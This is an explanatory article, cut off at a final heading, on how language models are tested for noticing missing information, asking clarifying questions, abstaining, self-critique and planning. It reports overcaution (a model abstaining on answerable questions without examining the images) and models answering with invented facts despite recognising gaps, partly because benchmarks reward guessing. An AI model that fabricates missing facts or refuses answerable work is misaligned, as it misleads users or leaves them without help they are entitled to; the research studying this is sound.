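# How language models are tested on noticing missing information, criticising their own work and planning

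## What are these abilities, and why do ordinary tests miss them?

Language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to text, and some also take images. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns the statistical patterns of language from a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce false statements. Many recent systems are also reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out a long chain of working before answering.

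A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it act over many steps through tools such as a file editor, a search engine or a database. The model usually works in a loop, choosing an action, using a tool to carry it out, and then choosing the next action in light of what came back. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) defines the harness as everything around that loop, including the tools, the memory, the permissions and the rules for what happens when a step fails. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks under one harness and 55.4% under another. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. If the harness provides no way to reach the user, the agent cannot ask a question, however capable the model is.

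Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Most benchmarks supply a complete task and score the final answer. This works well enough for arithmetic but badly for three abilities that matter when people give models real jobs: noticing that information is missing and asking for it, finding and correcting faults in their own output, and breaking a goal into a workable plan.

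### One delivery schedule, three abilities

Suppose a food wholesaler tells an agent to draw up tomorrow's schedule for three drivers and twenty stops. The agent can read the orders, a map and the staff file. The file lists finishing times for two of the drivers but not for the third, who drives the only refrigerated van. One restaurant has ordered fish and takes deliveries only after five.

The agent first has to notice that the missing finishing time matters, while other gaps in the file, such as the driver's middle name, do not. It then has to ask the wholesaler for the finishing time, which researchers call asking a clarifying question. If nobody can answer, the agent should decline to settle the fish delivery and explain why, which is called abstention.

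A task that lacks a needed fact is underspecified. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes this from ambiguity. An ambiguous request has more than one reading, while an underspecified one states the problem clearly but leaves out something needed to solve it. "Do the hospital first" would be ambiguous if the list held two hospitals. Not every paper keeps to this distinction, but it is useful because the wording of a request may not show that a fact is missing.

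Once the agent knows the finishing time, it has to plan the schedule by assigning the stops and putting them in order, while respecting opening hours and the limits of each van. Then it has to check its work. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries", and self-critique as the case where the model assesses its own output. In this example, self-critique means rereading the schedule and finding that the second driver is due at two addresses at eleven. A useful correction also leaves the sound parts of the schedule unchanged.

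These abilities can fail separately. An agent that assumes a six o'clock finish may still produce a consistent schedule, and checking that schedule for contradictions will not reveal that the agent invented the finish time.

The three lines of research developed separately. Work on clarification comes from dialogue systems and conversational search, where datasets such as Qulac (2019) and ClariQ (2020) supplied clarifying questions for unclear queries. Interest in self-critique grew with the critique-and-revision prompts of 2023, such as Self-Refine, which has a model comment on its own draft and then rewrite it. Automated planning is decades older than language models. Its researchers write programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, and PlanBench later tested language models on such problems.

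### Why a guess scores as well as a question

Suppose the third driver does finish at six. One agent asks, learns this, and schedules the fish for half past five. Another doesn't notice that the finishing time is missing, assumes six, and produces the same schedule. A grader that sees only the schedule gives both full marks. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the standard programming and database benchmarks.

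The careful agent does even worse when the benchmark provides nobody to ask. Kalai and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error, a blank or "I don't know". If half of all drivers finish at six, guessing "six" earns 0.5 points on average, and abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues imagine two otherwise similar models, one that signals its uncertainty and one that always guesses. The model that guesses scores higher on most current benchmarks, so developers who tune their models to those benchmarks may be tuning them to guess.

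A model can supply missing information from memory when it would otherwise need a lucky guess. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, an agent repairs the code and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly mention. GPT-5.2 still solved it, and its written working showed that it had recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

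Benchmark designers know about such gaps and mostly treat them as defects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions. OpenAI removed the flagged tasks. One task in the original set required a warning message with exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. Removing such tasks is fair, but it also removed many cases in which the agent should have asked a question. The same gaps could test whether an agent asks if it had access to someone who knows the answer.

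Real users don't screen their queries this way. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 queries that people had sent to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. The language models it tested asked for that information in fewer than 11% of those cases.

Ordinary tests detect bad planning better than failures in the other two abilities, because an unworkable plan, such as a schedule no driver could follow, will usually fail. But a single score for the final result doesn't distinguish a bad plan from a good plan carried out badly.

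### What a model can do and what it does unprompted

A model may recognise a gap when told to look for one, and still ignore the same gap when it is simply given the task. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When the prompt told the models to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of them identified a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80%. When the prompt told them to answer the questions, even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on about 5% of the ambiguous ones at most.

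Many of the models also labelled clear questions ambiguous when told to judge, so part of their apparent recognition may be a readiness to find a problem once the prompt raises the possibility. The models are also old (the newest from OpenAI is GPT-4.1), but newer ones still usually don't ask for clarification. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users with varied personalities, who leave some of their requirements unstated, mostly when they want information. On those information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

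*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities. More of a capability is always better. A propensity is a tendency that can be too weak or too strong, so the paper models the chance of success as highest within an ideal band and lower on either side. Asking questions fits this model, because an agent that never asks will sometimes assign the fish to a driver who has gone home, while one that calls the wholesaler about each of the twenty stops doesn't save anyone work.

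A test of whether a model asks for missing information also needs tasks where nothing is missing and the model should proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the same advice for behaviours in general, because one-sided tests produce one-sided optimisation. A published score should also come with the exact instruction the model received. If the prompt included "check whether anything is missing", the result is evidence that the model can notice gaps, but it predicts little about how the model will behave when a user doesn't add that line.

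### The full-information condition

The agent may fail to produce a working schedule because it cannot route twenty stops even with complete information. To rule this out, researchers run a full-information condition, in which the agent receives every fact that the test otherwise withholds. The drop in success from that condition to the incomplete one is the effect of the missing information.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 software repairs in three settings. In the first, the agent received the full description of the fault. In the second, it received a less detailed summary and could not ask questions. In the third, it received the summary and could question a simulated user, a language model that had the full description and answered only from it. Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 89% of its full-description performance in the third setting. But the prompt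 required the agent to ask questions, because the models otherwise worked without asking by default. The 89% therefore measures how well the model gets and uses answers when it is told to ask.

Trinh and colleagues let the agent decide when to ask for information. Each of their 300 tasks contains three to five obstacles, such as a missing value or two contradictory instructions, and the agent has a tool for asking about them. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only tasks that reference models passed at most 5% of the time without the tool. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when given full information, but only 39.3% when it had to judge when to ask. On the programming tasks, its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. The two studies use different tasks and models, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if the models' main weakness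 were deciding when to ask.

### Counting questions and attempts

Precision and recall measure the quality of an agent's questions. Precision is the share of its questions that ask about something that is missing. Recall is the share of the missing facts that its questions recover. Suppose the delivery task hides four facts. One agent asks three questions, and two of them each recover a fact, so its precision is 2/3, or 67%, and its recall is 2/4, or 50%. A second agent asks forty questions, and four of them together recover all four facts, so its recall is 100% but its precision is only 10%.

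An ordinary average puts the two almost level, at 58% and 55%. For this reason researchers often use the harmonic mean, also called F1, which stays low when either number is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first agent now scores 57% and the second 18%. This single score doesn't show how an agent failed, so it is worth reading precision and recall as well. *Asking but Missing (2026)*, a study of plain-language questions put to databases, looked at the cases that models got wrong and found that precision was consistently high while recall varied more. The models asked mostly sensible questions but failed to raise some decisions that they should have asked about.

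A model's output varies from run to run, so the number of attempts matters too. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Anthropic contrasts it with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds three times in four and its attempts are independent, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. The choice of measure matters particularly when an agent can guess the missing fact. An agent with an even chance of guessing the driver's finishing time would reach a pass@3 of 88% without asking anyone. Trinh and colleagues report pass@3, which is safe only because they chose missing facts that an agent was very unlikely to guess.

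### Who does the marking

A program is the cheapest and most consistent grader. It can also check what the agent did, not just what it wrote. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, and the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. But a program with faulty checks will give wrong grades. OpenAI's 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified examined 138 tasks that a strong model had not solved reliably and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, so they rejected repairs that worked. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the successor benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, found the opposite fault in some tests, which checked too little and accepted incomplete repairs.

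People can judge things that no program can check, such as whether a question was reasonable or a plan was sensible. But they are slow and expensive. They also disagree with each other, which is why OpenAI had five engineers review each suspect task in that audit.

The third option is to use another language model as the grader. It can grade free text and far more cases than people could read. Many tests of whether a model asks for missing information depend on such a grader. In HiL-Bench, for example, a language model judges whether each question addresses a registered gap in the information. The grader's verdicts can vary between runs, and Anthropic recommends calibrating them against human judgement.

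A more specific worry is that a model grading reasoning may overlook flaws when the final answer is correct. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models mathematical solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning, for example with the steps shuffled or an essential one deleted. The best grader, Claude Fable 5, noticed that something was wrong in 83.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 51.6%, although every model tested could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself. The models often worked out the answer, saw that it matched, and passed the solution. Human volunteers caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions in an easier selection, but did little better than chance when a step had been deleted. Like an ordinary benchmark, a model grader with this bias would give the agent that guessed six o'clock the same mark as the one that asked.

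## Can a model tell that it lacks the information to answer?

### Four kinds of gap

A request may leave out a fact that the answer depends on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg/kg. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't stated. The model should ask for the weight, or abstain if nobody can reply.

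A question's wording may also be ambiguous. Su and Cardie give the example "Who played Annie?", which is ambiguous because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions had different actresses. The model should ask which version the user means or, since there are only three, give all the answers.

A question with a false premise needs a different response. If the wholesaler in the delivery example asks for the fourth driver's route but the firm has only three drivers, no extra detail will make the question answerable, so the model should point out the mistake.

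Sometimes the model doesn't know a fact that exists, such as the year a small town's library opened. Asking the user is usually pointless, because the user is the one who wants to find out. The model should look the fact up, pass the question to someone who knows, or admit that it doesn't know.

AbstentionBench covers all four gaps, but the only questions it labels as beyond the model's knowledge are about events after the model's training. It also includes questions that nobody can answer and questions whose answers depend on personal opinion.

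### Deleting a condition

The simplest way to test whether a model notices missing information is to take a question with a known answer and delete something the answer depends on. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the resulting questions formally. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow from the premises P. A complete question has exactly one answer, so |F(P, Q)| = 1. Deleting a premise leaves a smaller set P′, and the question has a missing premise if |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1, meaning that no answer follows or several are possible.

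In one school problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in a week. The answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres, but it can't be calculated without the sprint length. Fan and colleagues deleted one number from each of 582 problems like this and checked by hand that the results were unsolvable. They also deleted a condition from each of 58 competition problems, and made 300 easy cases by attaching one problem's question to another problem's story. The table shows how often four models abstained.

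| Model | Question doesn't match story | Number deleted from school problem | Condition deleted from competition problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 93.0% | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.3% | 16.5% | 3.8% |

Models nearly always objected when a story about cookies ended in a question about pencils. They did much worse when they had to work through the problem to discover that information was missing.

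AbstentionBench applies the idea more widely, with 20 datasets on subjects including mathematics, medical diagnosis and search queries. Its main score is recall, here the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. The datasets also include answerable questions, which show whether a model refuses everything. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) drew a sample of 8,220 prompts from the benchmark, of which 44.7% were unanswerable.

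Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer to almost zero on a set of medical cases. Model size made little difference. The Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained about as well as the one with 8 billion.

Results also depend on what counts as abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues include replies that express uncertainty or caveats. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks physics questions about videos, counts a hedged reply as an answer if the model still commits to one. "Probably 100 mg, but it depends on her weight" could therefore count as abstaining under Kirichenko and colleagues' rule, but would count as an answer under the *TRAPSBench* rule.

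### What reasoning training changed

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, although they had more room to discover that a condition was missing. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning training had improved accuracy. Letting one of the reasoning models work for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse.

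A likely cause is that this kind of training usually rewards correct final answers to problems that have one, so the model gets no practice at declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed an open model through successive stages of training and found that it abstained less often after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with six model families. They warned the models in the prompt that information might be missing, but the reasoning versions still had a larger gap between answering and abstaining than the ordinary versions. The reasoning versions also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in the analysis. This comparison somewhat favours the people, because they chose between two buttons, one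 of them labelled "Not definitively answerable", while the models wrote free text.

The pattern isn't universal. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model o1 had the best abstention rate on the school problems. The before-and-after comparisons also use open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how reasoning training affected the largest closed models.

In 95.5% of the school problems with a deleted number, DeepSeek R1 expressed doubt in its written working that the problem was solvable, typically around the second step, but it abstained in only 16.5%. It wrote 3,246 tokens (word fragments) on average, against 1,226 for the complete versions. Some of this doubt may be a verbal habit. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the working as abstentions, precision fell because the models also voiced doubts about questions they could answer.

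In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure. They had a language model check whether the tested model's reasoning explicitly recognised that information was missing, and validated its judgements against human ones. On incomplete questions, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model recognised the gap 45.3% of the time but declined to answer 18.6% of the time. For a Qwen model the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. Both models therefore answered most of the questions they had recognised as incomplete.

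Instructing the models to check first that they had all the necessary information removed much of the second problem. Abstention rose sharply, to 52.7% for DeepSeek and 65.8% for Qwen, while accuracy on complete questions fell by about three points for each.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also tested whether a model internally recognises that a problem is unanswerable. They trained simple classifiers on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. By the end of the model's reasoning, most classifiers could separate answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. The researchers also interrupted failed runs and asked the model to explain why the problem was unanswerable, which it often could. This second result is weaker evidence, because by asking this the researchers told the model that the problem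 had a flaw.

### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

In a May 2026 study, Su and Cardie made the same separation for ambiguous wording. Their questions come from AmbigQA, a dataset that lists the possible readings of each ambiguous question. Some questions leave out a date ("Who was the president?"). Others leave out the level of detail, such as "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle.

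When told to judge whether questions were ambiguous, GPT-4o correctly labelled 80.3% of the ambiguous ones, but when told to answer them, it asked for clarification on only 0.5%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 75.5% and 0.3%. No model refused more than 1.7% of the ambiguous questions, so the models weren't declining to answer instead.

But GPT-4o also labelled about 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, and GPT-4.1 about 52%. The gap between each model's rates for ambiguous and clear questions is a better measure of how well it tells them apart. That gap is 18 points for GPT-4o and 24 for GPT-4.1. The same comparison is needed when testing whether models ask for clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it did so for 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the clear ones, so its requests had no visible connection with ambiguity.

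Su and Cardie then repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's clarification rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Haiku's roughly halved. GPT-4o's rate of recognising ambiguity when told to judge it also fell, from 80.3% to 62.4%. A passage about the 1982 *Annie* doesn't show that the user meant that version. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat the presence of documents as a sign that the question is answerable. If so, an assistant may ask fewer questions simply because it searches before it replies.

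Because the study changes only the instruction, it can separate whether a model recognises ambiguity from how it responds to it. A count of clarifying questions alone would suggest that GPT-4o could barely recognise ambiguity. The distinction also matters for fixing the problem, because telling a model to check for gaps can help only if the model can find them. Not every direct answer in the study was a mistake, since the prompt asked for an answer and many ambiguous questions have one reading that most people would intend.

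### Asking for a better view

Information can be missing from an image too. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models that take images as well as text. In one of its seven scenarios, the model has to identify an object hidden behind toy blocks. It chooses between four object names, "I do not know", and suggestions such as moving the blocks. If it suggests moving them, it gets a new image with the blocks moved. The model fails if it abstains, names the wrong object or runs out of turns. Other scenarios use blurred photographs, unfinished sketches and unhelpful camera angles.

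To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers removed images that the models identified at first sight at least a quarter of the time. They also tested the models on clear images. Average accuracy was 79.8% with clear images and 17.5% when the models had to ask for a better view. For the hidden objects, it fell from 98.3% to 8.2%, and o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 all scored zero when they had to ask. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the comparison leaves little doubt that they had trouble getting a better view, not recognising the objects.

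Some models chose suggestions often, so De Min and colleagues replaced the sensible ones with nonsense, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch. One version of LLaVA-NeXT then chose suggestions in 49% of cases, up from 37%. Its apparent requests for help had mostly been a way to avoid answering "I do not know". LLaVA-OV-7B chose suggestions 86% less often, as it should if it was reading them, but it had rarely chosen them before.

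Telling the models that moving the object might reveal more information didn't help much. Accuracy rose to 25.8%, and in 16% of runs the models kept making suggestions until they ran out of moves.

Training worked better. De Min and colleagues trained two small models with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded replies more likely. A correct name earned 1, a valid suggestion earned a fixed amount r, and anything else earned 0. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average, so the model should guess when p is greater than r and make a suggestion when p is smaller. With r at 0.75, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 11.0% to 38.6%. With r at 1, a valid suggestion always earned at least as much as a guess, and the model made an average of 15.1 suggestions per run and rarely reached an answer. The second model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, did not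 have this problem and reached 40.7% accuracy with r at 1.

Qwen learned to ask by training only on sketches and everyday photographs, but some of the improvement carried over to other scenarios. On videos of objects changing, its accuracy rose from 12.4% to 55.6%. On the objects behind blocks, it rose from zero to only 13.6%, although the model can identify all of them in plain view.

### Answering or handing over

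The tests described so far remove information from the question. To test whether a model can tell that it doesn't know a fact, researchers need a measure of its confidence. The model's own description of its confidence may be unreliable, because a model trained on human writing can produce plausible statements of doubt that are unconnected to what it knows. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, instead adapts a method from experiments on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial.

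In the Delegate Game, the model first sees how a simulated teammate performed on Ackerman's 50 practice questions. It then chooses whether to answer each new question itself or hand it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the number the team gets right. Ackerman has already tested the model on the same questions without a teammate, so he knows which ones it tends to get wrong. A model with useful access to its own confidence should hand those over.

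A model could also hand over questions that merely look hard, so Ackerman statistically controlled for subject, question length and other visible signs of difficulty. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation between handing a question over and getting it wrong when answering alone never exceeded 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Being wrong is an imperfect sign of being unsure, because a model can be confidently wrong. For models that disclose the probabilities they assign to each option, Ackerman also used entropy, which measures how widely those probabilities are spread:

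H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With four options, the entropy is 0.24 bits if a model gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of the others, and 2 bits, the maximum, if it gives each option 25%. The correlation between entropy and handing over reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Some models therefore seem to use an internal signal of confidence, but weakly.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better partner would have achieved alone, and it did so on two of the question sets. Several models hardly ever handed questions over, even when the teammate had answered every practice question correctly. This was especially common in OpenAI's models, so Ackerman suspected that it came from post-training.

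### Has the model found a gap, or is it just cautious?

Training could also give a model the opposite habit. A model that often abstains may have noticed that information is missing, or it may have learned to be cautious on all sorts of questions. This objection is more pressing for the models of 2026, because some of them abstain a great deal.

*EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about changes in land use over four decades of satellite images. Twelve of the questions can't be answered from the evidence, and each model attempted them three times. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 35 of these 36 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 36, and the older Gemini 3 Flash in 5. Opus and Astra differed much more on answerable questions that required recognising something in the images, where Opus abstained in 4.2% of runs and Astra in 38.8%. In 95% of those abstentions Astra hadn't looked at any of the images,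 so it can't have judged the images inadequate.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, built a test around this comparison. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain, and asked each one twice in the same wording, once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across eight models. Only ChatGPT Astra (63.0% to 74.1%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (36.1% to 46.9%) showed statistically significant increases after correction for the number of tests. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost never abstained in either version.

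Astra's 63% false abstention rate may reflect more than style. Its published scores imply that, when the correct answer was available and it chose to respond, it was right about nine times in ten, compared with between 52% and 69% of the time for the other models. Unless Astra knows far more about the Arctic than they do, it was mostly abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. That is a sensible response to not knowing a fact, although the benchmark counts it as false abstention. But when the correct answer was removed, Astra still chose a wrong option 26% of the time. It had picked the correct answer on about 34% of the questions when it could, so in many cases it apparently knew the answer, didn't find it on the list, and chose another option instead. No Arctic expert checked the questions, so some of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible.

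Pairing each incomplete question with a complete version shows whether a model is cautious about questions in general, but it can't rule out that the model is reacting to traces of the editing. In three of AbstentionBench's datasets, for example, the unanswerable versions are conspicuously short because everything before the final question has been deleted. Wilcox and colleagues avoid this problem by changing only the options, and Fan and colleagues reduce it by deleting a single number.

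Another control is to ask the model what is wrong with the question. Liu and colleagues prompted models to give a reason with every "I don't know" and compared the reasons with reference explanations. Qwen3-14B abstained on 54.2% of their unanswerable mathematics problems and gave the correct reason on 48.2%. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model abstained much less often, on 16.9%, and gave the correct reason on 14.4%. Both models correctly explained the flaw in more than four in five of their abstentions, which a cautious style alone would be unlikely to produce.

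## Does it ask for the fact that matters?

A model that detects it can't answer yet still has to work out what to ask. In the delivery example, it should ask for the driver's finishing time, not a detail that doesn't affect the answer. For many everyday requests, people would disagree about which question is best. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using problems for which a program can work out the right question.

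### Janet's eggs

Li and colleagues write each problem as a constraint satisfaction problem, which has five parts:

- X, the variables, which are the quantities or facts in the problem
- D, the domains, which are the values each variable could take
- C, the constraints, which relate the variables to each other
- A, the assignments, which are the values already known
- y, the target, which is what the user wants to find out

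In the smallest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user asks how many she has now. The variables are the eggs she had (x₀), the eggs she ate (x₁) and the eggs she has now (y), and each is a whole number. The only constraint is y = x₀ − x₁, and the only known value is x₁ = 1.

A problem is underspecified if the constraints and known values don't determine the target. Janet's problem is underspecified because she would have 4 eggs left if she had started with 5, and 11 if she had started with 12. A sufficient set is a set of variables whose values, if added to the problem, would determine the target. Here {x₀} is sufficient, but {x₁} isn't, because x₁ is already known and y still can't be found. The set {x₀, x₁} is also sufficient, but asking for x₁ is unnecessary, so QuestBench looks for the smallest sufficient set.

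QuestBench uses only problems that become solvable with one more fact, to keep the scoring simple, plus some planning problems that need no question. The model picks its question from a list. For Janet's eggs, the options are to ask about x₀, ask about x₁, or say that no question is needed, so a random guess is right one time in three.

The logic problems have many more options. They give rules about an imaginary person called Alice. Suppose that if Alice is smart, she is jittery; if she is jittery and worried, she is pleasant; and if she is pleasant, she is worried. The model is told that she is smart and has to find out whether she is pleasant. It can work out that she is jittery. If she is also worried, she must be pleasant, and if she isn't worried, she can't be. The model should therefore ask "Is Alice worried?", and a question about an unrelated trait wouldn't help. The real problems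 have 38 variables on average.

In the planning problems, the model has to find the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks without knowing exactly how they are stacked at the start. The right question is the one whose answer determines which sequence of moves is shortest.

### Solving the problem and finding the question

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, chose the right question for 91.3% of the mathematical word problems and 98.0% of a set written as equations, but for only 49.9% of the logic problems and 42.3% of the planning problems. These scores are out of date, since Li and colleagues finished their experiments in March 2025. Part of the gap arises because the mathematical problems offer fewer options, with only 3.5 variables on average. A simple program that searched up to ten steps deep still found the right question for 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the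 planning problems.

To check whether the models asked the wrong questions because they couldn't solve the problems, Li and colleagues restored the missing fact and had the models solve the completed versions. They then rescored each model's questions using only the problems it had solved. This raised Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's planning score from 47.3% to 53.8%. Its logic score stayed at 37.4% because it had solved all 1,150 completed problems, even though it had picked the wrong question for most of them.

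The logic result is weaker than it looks because a model could often pass the check by guessing. Each completed problem has a yes-or-no answer, and a model passed if it solved at least one completed version. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, passed on 1,101 of the 1,150 problems although it almost never chose the right question. Newer results, described below, support the same conclusion more firmly.

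Li and colleagues also found that noticing that a problem is incomplete correlates only weakly with identifying what it lacks. The correlation was only about 0.1 in logic and planning, and between 0.2 and 0.3 in mathematics. The tests of abstention in the previous section are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would ask the right question. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) found a similar gap in agents that answer difficult questions by searching. Prompts with guidance on clarification raised the agents' average F1 score for detecting ambiguity from 45.3% to 64.9%, but raised the share of correct final answers only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

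### When several facts are missing

QuestBench ends after one question, but a real request may lack several facts. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* extends the method to problems with up to four missing facts and tests newer models. Its benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge.

The paper uses k for the size of the smallest sufficient set. Suppose an animal can swim and must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers will always identify it, so k is 3. A lucky model may need fewer questions, because gills alone identify the shark.

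When asked how many facts a logic problem lacked, the models tested in the paper said "none" in only 0.6% of cases. Every problem in that test was incomplete, however, so the result doesn't show that they could tell incomplete problems from complete ones. The models also counted badly. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of the problems lacking one fact, 50.0% of those lacking two and 25.5% of those lacking three. When two facts were missing, the models guessed too low over four times as often as too high.

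In MT-InfoSeek, models often failed to identify the missing facts even when told how many there were. With one fact missing, GPT-5 picked it 58.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 78.0%. With three missing, GPT-5 named the right three 16.5% of the time. The one-fact figures are the closest thing to QuestBench logic scores for newer models, but the tests differ. MT-InfoSeek forbids some questions that would also settle the problem, so that only one set of facts counts as correct.

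MT-InfoSeek also gives the firmer evidence that solving a problem and finding the right question are separate skills. When given the missing fact, the open model Qwen3.5-27B solved every logic problem that lacked one fact, which it could not have done by guessing. But it picked the right fact only 47.0% of the time when told just that one was missing.

### Knowing when to stop

In the main MT-InfoSeek test, the model asks one question at a time, sees the answer, and decides whether to ask again. In the logic problems, a program answers the model's questions. When the rules allow more than one answer, the program gives the one that leaves the problem unsolved for longest, so the model can't rely on luck. The test records whether the model gathered enough facts to determine the answer, and whether it kept asking after that. The table shows the results for logic problems.

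| Model | Missing facts | Average questions | Gathered enough facts | Kept asking afterwards | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2.1 | 100% | 58.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 4.7 | 95.5% | 81.5% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 1.3 | 94.5% | 21.3% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 2.8 | 40.5% | 27.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1.8 | 92.3% | 39.3% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 3.2 | 38.0% | 29.0% | 69.8% |

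GPT-5 nearly always gathered enough facts to answer, but it usually didn't stop once it had them. The Gemini models often answered too soon when three facts were missing. Their accuracy partly hides this, because the answers are yes or no and a guess can be right. If Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly whenever it had enough facts and guessed the rest of the time, it would be right about 70% of the time, close to its actual 67.5%.

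Which mistake is worse depends on how burdensome each question is. MT-InfoSeek treats all questions as equally burdensome, so GPT-5's extra questions do little harm there. They would matter more if each one interrupted a busy person or required a blood test.

Both habits seem to vary with the type of problem. On school mathematics in equation form, models hardly ever asked too much; GPT-5-mini, for example, asked an average of 3.99 questions when four facts were missing. On problems about networks of genes that switch each other on and off, Gemini 3.1 Pro no longer stopped early. With three facts missing, it gathered enough information to predict the network's final state in 88.3% of runs, compared with 80.2% for GPT-5.

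In logic problems with two or three missing facts, runs in which the first question missed but the second found a needed fact did almost as well as runs that started correctly. The difference was within five percentage points for 12 of 14 models. The comparison leaves out runs that hadn't recovered by the second question, so it doesn't show how often models recover.

The order of the questions also matters in the medical problems, because one answer determines what to ask next. For example, a doctor needs to know whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic before choosing an examination. Models that asked in the wrong order reached fewer correct conclusions, even when they collected every necessary fact.

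These results show how models ask questions when they are instructed to. The logic prompt states that the initial facts are insufficient and that the model must ask questions before answering. When the researchers removed this reminder, models gathered enough information less often.

### How informative is a question?

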